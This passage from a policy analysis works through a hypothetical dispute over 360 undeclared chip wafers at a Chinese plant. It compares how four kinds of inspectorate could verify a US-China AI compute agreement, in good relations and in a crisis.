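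A month's exposure log is tiny by the standards of AI training, so this method should work more easily for lithography. Harack and colleagues also suggest that the two countries and a credible third party could each supply a recording device, so that everyone would notice if one device's record differed from the others. They know of no existing system that meets their full standard, and they think that verifying data centres this way would take several years of serious work. Even with better computers, someone would still have to inspect the machine and the recorder, because a matching code proves that nobody has changed the log since the device recorded it, but not that the device recorded every wafer.

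*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, proposes relying more on national intelligence agencies than on an international one to find hidden sites. It notes that states have spent decades building these agencies, and that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. An international agency with its own spies would create new risks for its members. Other countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other's violations.

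Intelligence would work less well for lithography. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that third parties find it hard to check, and the Netherlands might want more than an American claim before it cut off a Chinese plant. Baker and colleagues also propose employee interviews and whistleblower programmes. One of their interviewees said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's design, so these measures could be effective at a chip plant. But an engineer in Shanghai who reported a violation to Americans would take an enormous personal risk.

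### A gap of 360 wafers

A hypothetical dispute, with invented figures, shows how these choices would work in practice. Suppose the two governments have agreed on limits that allow one Chinese plant to make 3,000 wafers of 7-nanometre chips a month.

One of its immersion machines averages 200 wafers an hour while running, and it runs for 70 per cent of a 720-hour month. Its log therefore shows 100,800 exposures (200 × 720 × 0.7), counting one each time a wafer passes through. The plant declared 3,000 wafers with 30 exposures each on this machine, or 90,000 exposures. The 10,800 undeclared exposures are enough for another 360 wafers.

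If each wafer held 60 large processors and one in five worked, 360 wafers would produce 4,320 usable chips a month, or about 52,000 a year. That is about 3 per cent of the 1.6 million dies Huawei was aiming for in 2026, but ten machines with the same gap could add almost a third of that target.

The plant can offer an innocent explanation. When a pattern comes out misaligned, engineers wash off the light-sensitive coating and print the layer again, which adds an exposure but no wafer. They also run test wafers to check the machine. If rework normally adds 5 per cent to a plant's declared exposures and test wafers add 3 per cent, the two would explain 7,200 of the 10,800 exposures. The plant says that the other 3,600 came from an unusually bad month.

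Whether this gap would set off an automatic alarm depends on the threshold. Suppose the gaps at honest plants follow a bell curve with an average of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This plant's gap of 12 per cent is two standard deviations above the average. An alarm set at that level would produce about 94 false alarms a year from the 4,116 monthly logs of the 343 immersion machines in the latest estimate for China. That is nearly five times the 20 challenge inspections that Scher and colleagues would allow.

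With the threshold at three standard deviations, a gap of 14 per cent, there would be only five or six false alarms a year, and this plant would not cause one. But a cheat who knew the threshold could make up to about 180 extra wafers on each machine in a typical month without crossing it. Inspectors could detect some of this cheating by adding up each machine's gaps over a year, because gaps from honest bad months would tend to average out while those from steady cheating would accumulate.

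The individual entries might distinguish rework from undeclared wafers, though the monthly total cannot. Rework would appear as the same wafer returning with the same mask soon after its first exposure. Undeclared wafers would appear as 360 unfamiliar numbers, each returning about 30 times with different masks. A careful cheat would hide the undeclared wafers by recording them under the numbers of declared ones. The 10,800 extra exposures would then look like 3.6 repeats on each of the 3,000 declared wafers, as they would if they came from heavy rework.

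Records from the etching machines, which cut the printed pattern into the wafer, could expose this trick. Engineers rework a layer before they etch it, so a wafer exposed twice for one pattern is still etched only once. An undeclared wafer has to be etched after each of its exposures. In a simple process with one etching step per exposure, an honest plant would record about 90,000 etching steps on production wafers, and a plant with 360 secret wafers would record about 100,800. But an agreement limited to lithography machines might not give inspectors the right to see etching records, so a plant could withhold them without violating it.

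Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. The verifier first asks for clarification, then concentrates its checks on the suspicious site. If doubts remain, it asks for more intrusive access than the rules normally allow, which here would mean the etching records. In an extreme case, it can demand a pause in operations. It can also impose a partial penalty to stop a country from committing many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one.

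A pause would be a poor choice at this plant. The machine makes 100 declared wafers a day and might be making 12 undeclared ones, so switching it off would make an honest company lose about eight times as many wafers as it would stop a cheating company from making in secret.

### The same record under four inspectorates

Under party-on-party inspection, American officials would use one of their yearly visits to read the log at the plant, with Chinese escorts watching, and would report to Washington. If the plant refused to show the etching records, the two governments could discuss it in a joint commission like New START's, but the commission could make decisions only if both agreed, so the refusal would last until Beijing changed its mind. Washington would decide for itself whether the plant had cheated, and could respond by tightening export controls or leaving the agreement. This is the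 fastest way for Washington to reach a conclusion, but only officials of the government that suspected the plant could clear it if it were honest.

An ABACC-style agency would also send Americans to the plant, but they would report to an office shared by both countries. An American officer and a Chinese officer would assess the report together, and the Chinese officer might recognise rework that the Americans had mistaken for secret production. The agency could take a refusal to Beijing through the members of its governing body, as ABACC did in the case that took a week to resolve. But the 1991 agreement sets no general deadline, and a finding would usually need a Chinese vote. Without that vote, Washington would have the inspectors' report and no joint finding, but it could still suspend the agreement.

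Under a Euratom-style body, permanent inspectors would enter by legal right and read the log themselves. If the treaty listed etching records among the documents a plant must keep, the plant would have to produce them. If it refused, the body could go to a judge, who would rule within three days, and the Chinese authorities would then have to open the plant. With only two member states, neutral officials would need to sit on both the executive and the court to prevent deadlock. The body could then issue a warning or a penalty without a Chinese vote. But if a Chinese ministry ignored the order, the United States would be the only other member state pressing it to comply.

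A hybrid could combine parts of each proposal. Sealed recorders supplied by the United States, China and a third country would send monthly totals to both governments, while the detailed log stayed at the plant. A gap above the agreed threshold would automatically trigger a visit by one American inspector, one Chinese inspector and a neutral lithography engineer. The team could read the log and the etching records on site but could not take copies away. If the two governments could not agree on what the team had found, three neutral experts would decide the factual question by majority within, say, ten days.

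The hybrid would handle refusals by drawing on Baker and colleagues, who point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. If the team was still outside after 24 hours, the inspectorate would record a breach without a vote. This would avoid a dispute over whether the plant had cheated, because everyone could see whether it had let the team in. The agreement would need an exception for emergencies such as a chemical leak, which the neutral engineer could verify.

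If Beijing still said no, the experts would have to rely on the recorders' totals. They could find that the plant had refused access and left 10,800 exposures unexplained, but not that it had made 360 secret wafers. The agreement could set a limited penalty for that partial finding, such as a shorter ASML service licence. Like a Euratom-style court, the experts could not force the plant to open. The hybrid would also be the most complicated of the four inspectorates to negotiate, and choosing the neutral experts might take longer than agreeing on the rest.

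| | Party-on-party | ABACC-style | Euratom-style | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the detailed log | American officials | American inspectors; officers from both countries see their report | Permanent inspectors | Mixed team; both governments see only totals |
| Who may enter | American officials, within a yearly quota | Americans chosen by the agency | Permanent inspectors, by legal right | Mixed team, automatically after an alarm |
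| How long a refusal lasts | Until Beijing gives way | Until Beijing gives way | Three days, then a court order | 24 hours, then an automatic breach |
| Who decides | Each government for itself | Two American and two Chinese members | Executive and court with neutral members | Both governments, then three neutral experts |
| If China still says no | Washington acts alone or leaves | Deadlock; Washington may suspend | Court order without enforcement | Partial finding and limited penalty |
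| Result in good relations | Settled privately in days | Joint finding in about a week | Formal decision, probably within weeks | Joint finding in days; experts not needed |
| Result in a crisis | No visit and no shared result | Perhaps a report, but no finding | Order and decision that Beijing ignores | Partial finding that Beijing disputes |

The table is for a case where Washington suspects a plant in China. Its times for periods of good relations and its results for a crisis are estimates based on how the older inspectorates worked.

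### Good relations and a crisis

If relations were good, any of the four inspectorates would probably settle the case. Beijing would tell the plant to produce its etching records, an engineer would compare them with the log, and both sides would learn within days or weeks whether 360 wafers were missing from the declaration. If they were, the Chinese government could punish the plant itself and save the agreement.

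The arrangements would differ mostly in cost and credibility. Party-on-party inspection would be the cheapest because it needs no joint office, but Washington and Beijing could agree to overlook the extra wafers as part of a trade deal, and nobody else would know. An ABACC-style agency would make this harder because its officers would have seen the report, although a confidentiality rule would probably keep them quiet. The neutral members of a Euratom-style body, or the engineer on a hybrid team, would be the hardest to silence.

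Suppose the gap appears a week after Washington has announced new export controls and Beijing has recalled its ambassador. China stops issuing visas to American officials, so party-on-party inspection ends, as it did between the United States and Russia. Washington then has to judge the plant on an unexplained total. With relations that bad, it would probably assume the worst, even if the plant had only had a bad month.

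An ABACC-style agency would do a little better if its inspectors already held long-term visas. Its staff could order the visit without asking the governing body, and the inspectors might get in. If they did, the two officers at headquarters would face heavy pressure to read the log differently, and the governing body would almost certainly deadlock.

Of the four inspectorates, a Euratom-style body would change most between good relations and a crisis. When relations are good, it has the clearest powers of the four. In a crisis, its judge could order the plant to open on the third day, but Beijing could call the order foreign interference and ignore it. The body could still rule against the plant, but its most valuable power, direct access, would have failed publicly. Beijing might then leave altogether rather than defy a court every month.

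The hybrid would lose its inspectors too, but its recorders would keep working until someone disconnected them. If all three devices stopped sending data on the same day, that would be a breach that nobody could blame on rework. The neutral experts could work from their own countries with the data they already had. Their partial finding would not convince Beijing, but it might persuade the Dutch government to shorten ASML's service licence. It might also restrain Washington, because the experts could point out publicly that a 12 per cent gap could occur in a bad month.

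No inspectorate would quickly stop production at a plant that really was cheating with its government's protection. At 360 extra wafers a month, the plant would make 2,160 over a six-month crisis, or about 26,000 usable chips on the assumptions above. ASML's withdrawal would take more than six months to have its full effect.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would be riskier than the hybrid in a crisis. Washington would have all the technical body's data, Beijing could veto a challenge inspection, and the agreement would then allow Washington to attack computing equipment as a last resort if it believed it had credible evidence. Without that clause, both countries would still have the right to defend themselves, but a disputed log would not become a legal argument for using force.

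The results also look different if Beijing suspects a plant in Arizona, because the company could insist on a warrant and the President might be able to refuse a visit. Under party-on-party inspection, China could only complain or retaliate, and a Euratom-style court order would not help it much without a new American law. Under the hybrid, the President's refusal would be recorded as an American breach after 24 hours, and opponents in the Senate would surely ask why the United States should agree to that in advance.
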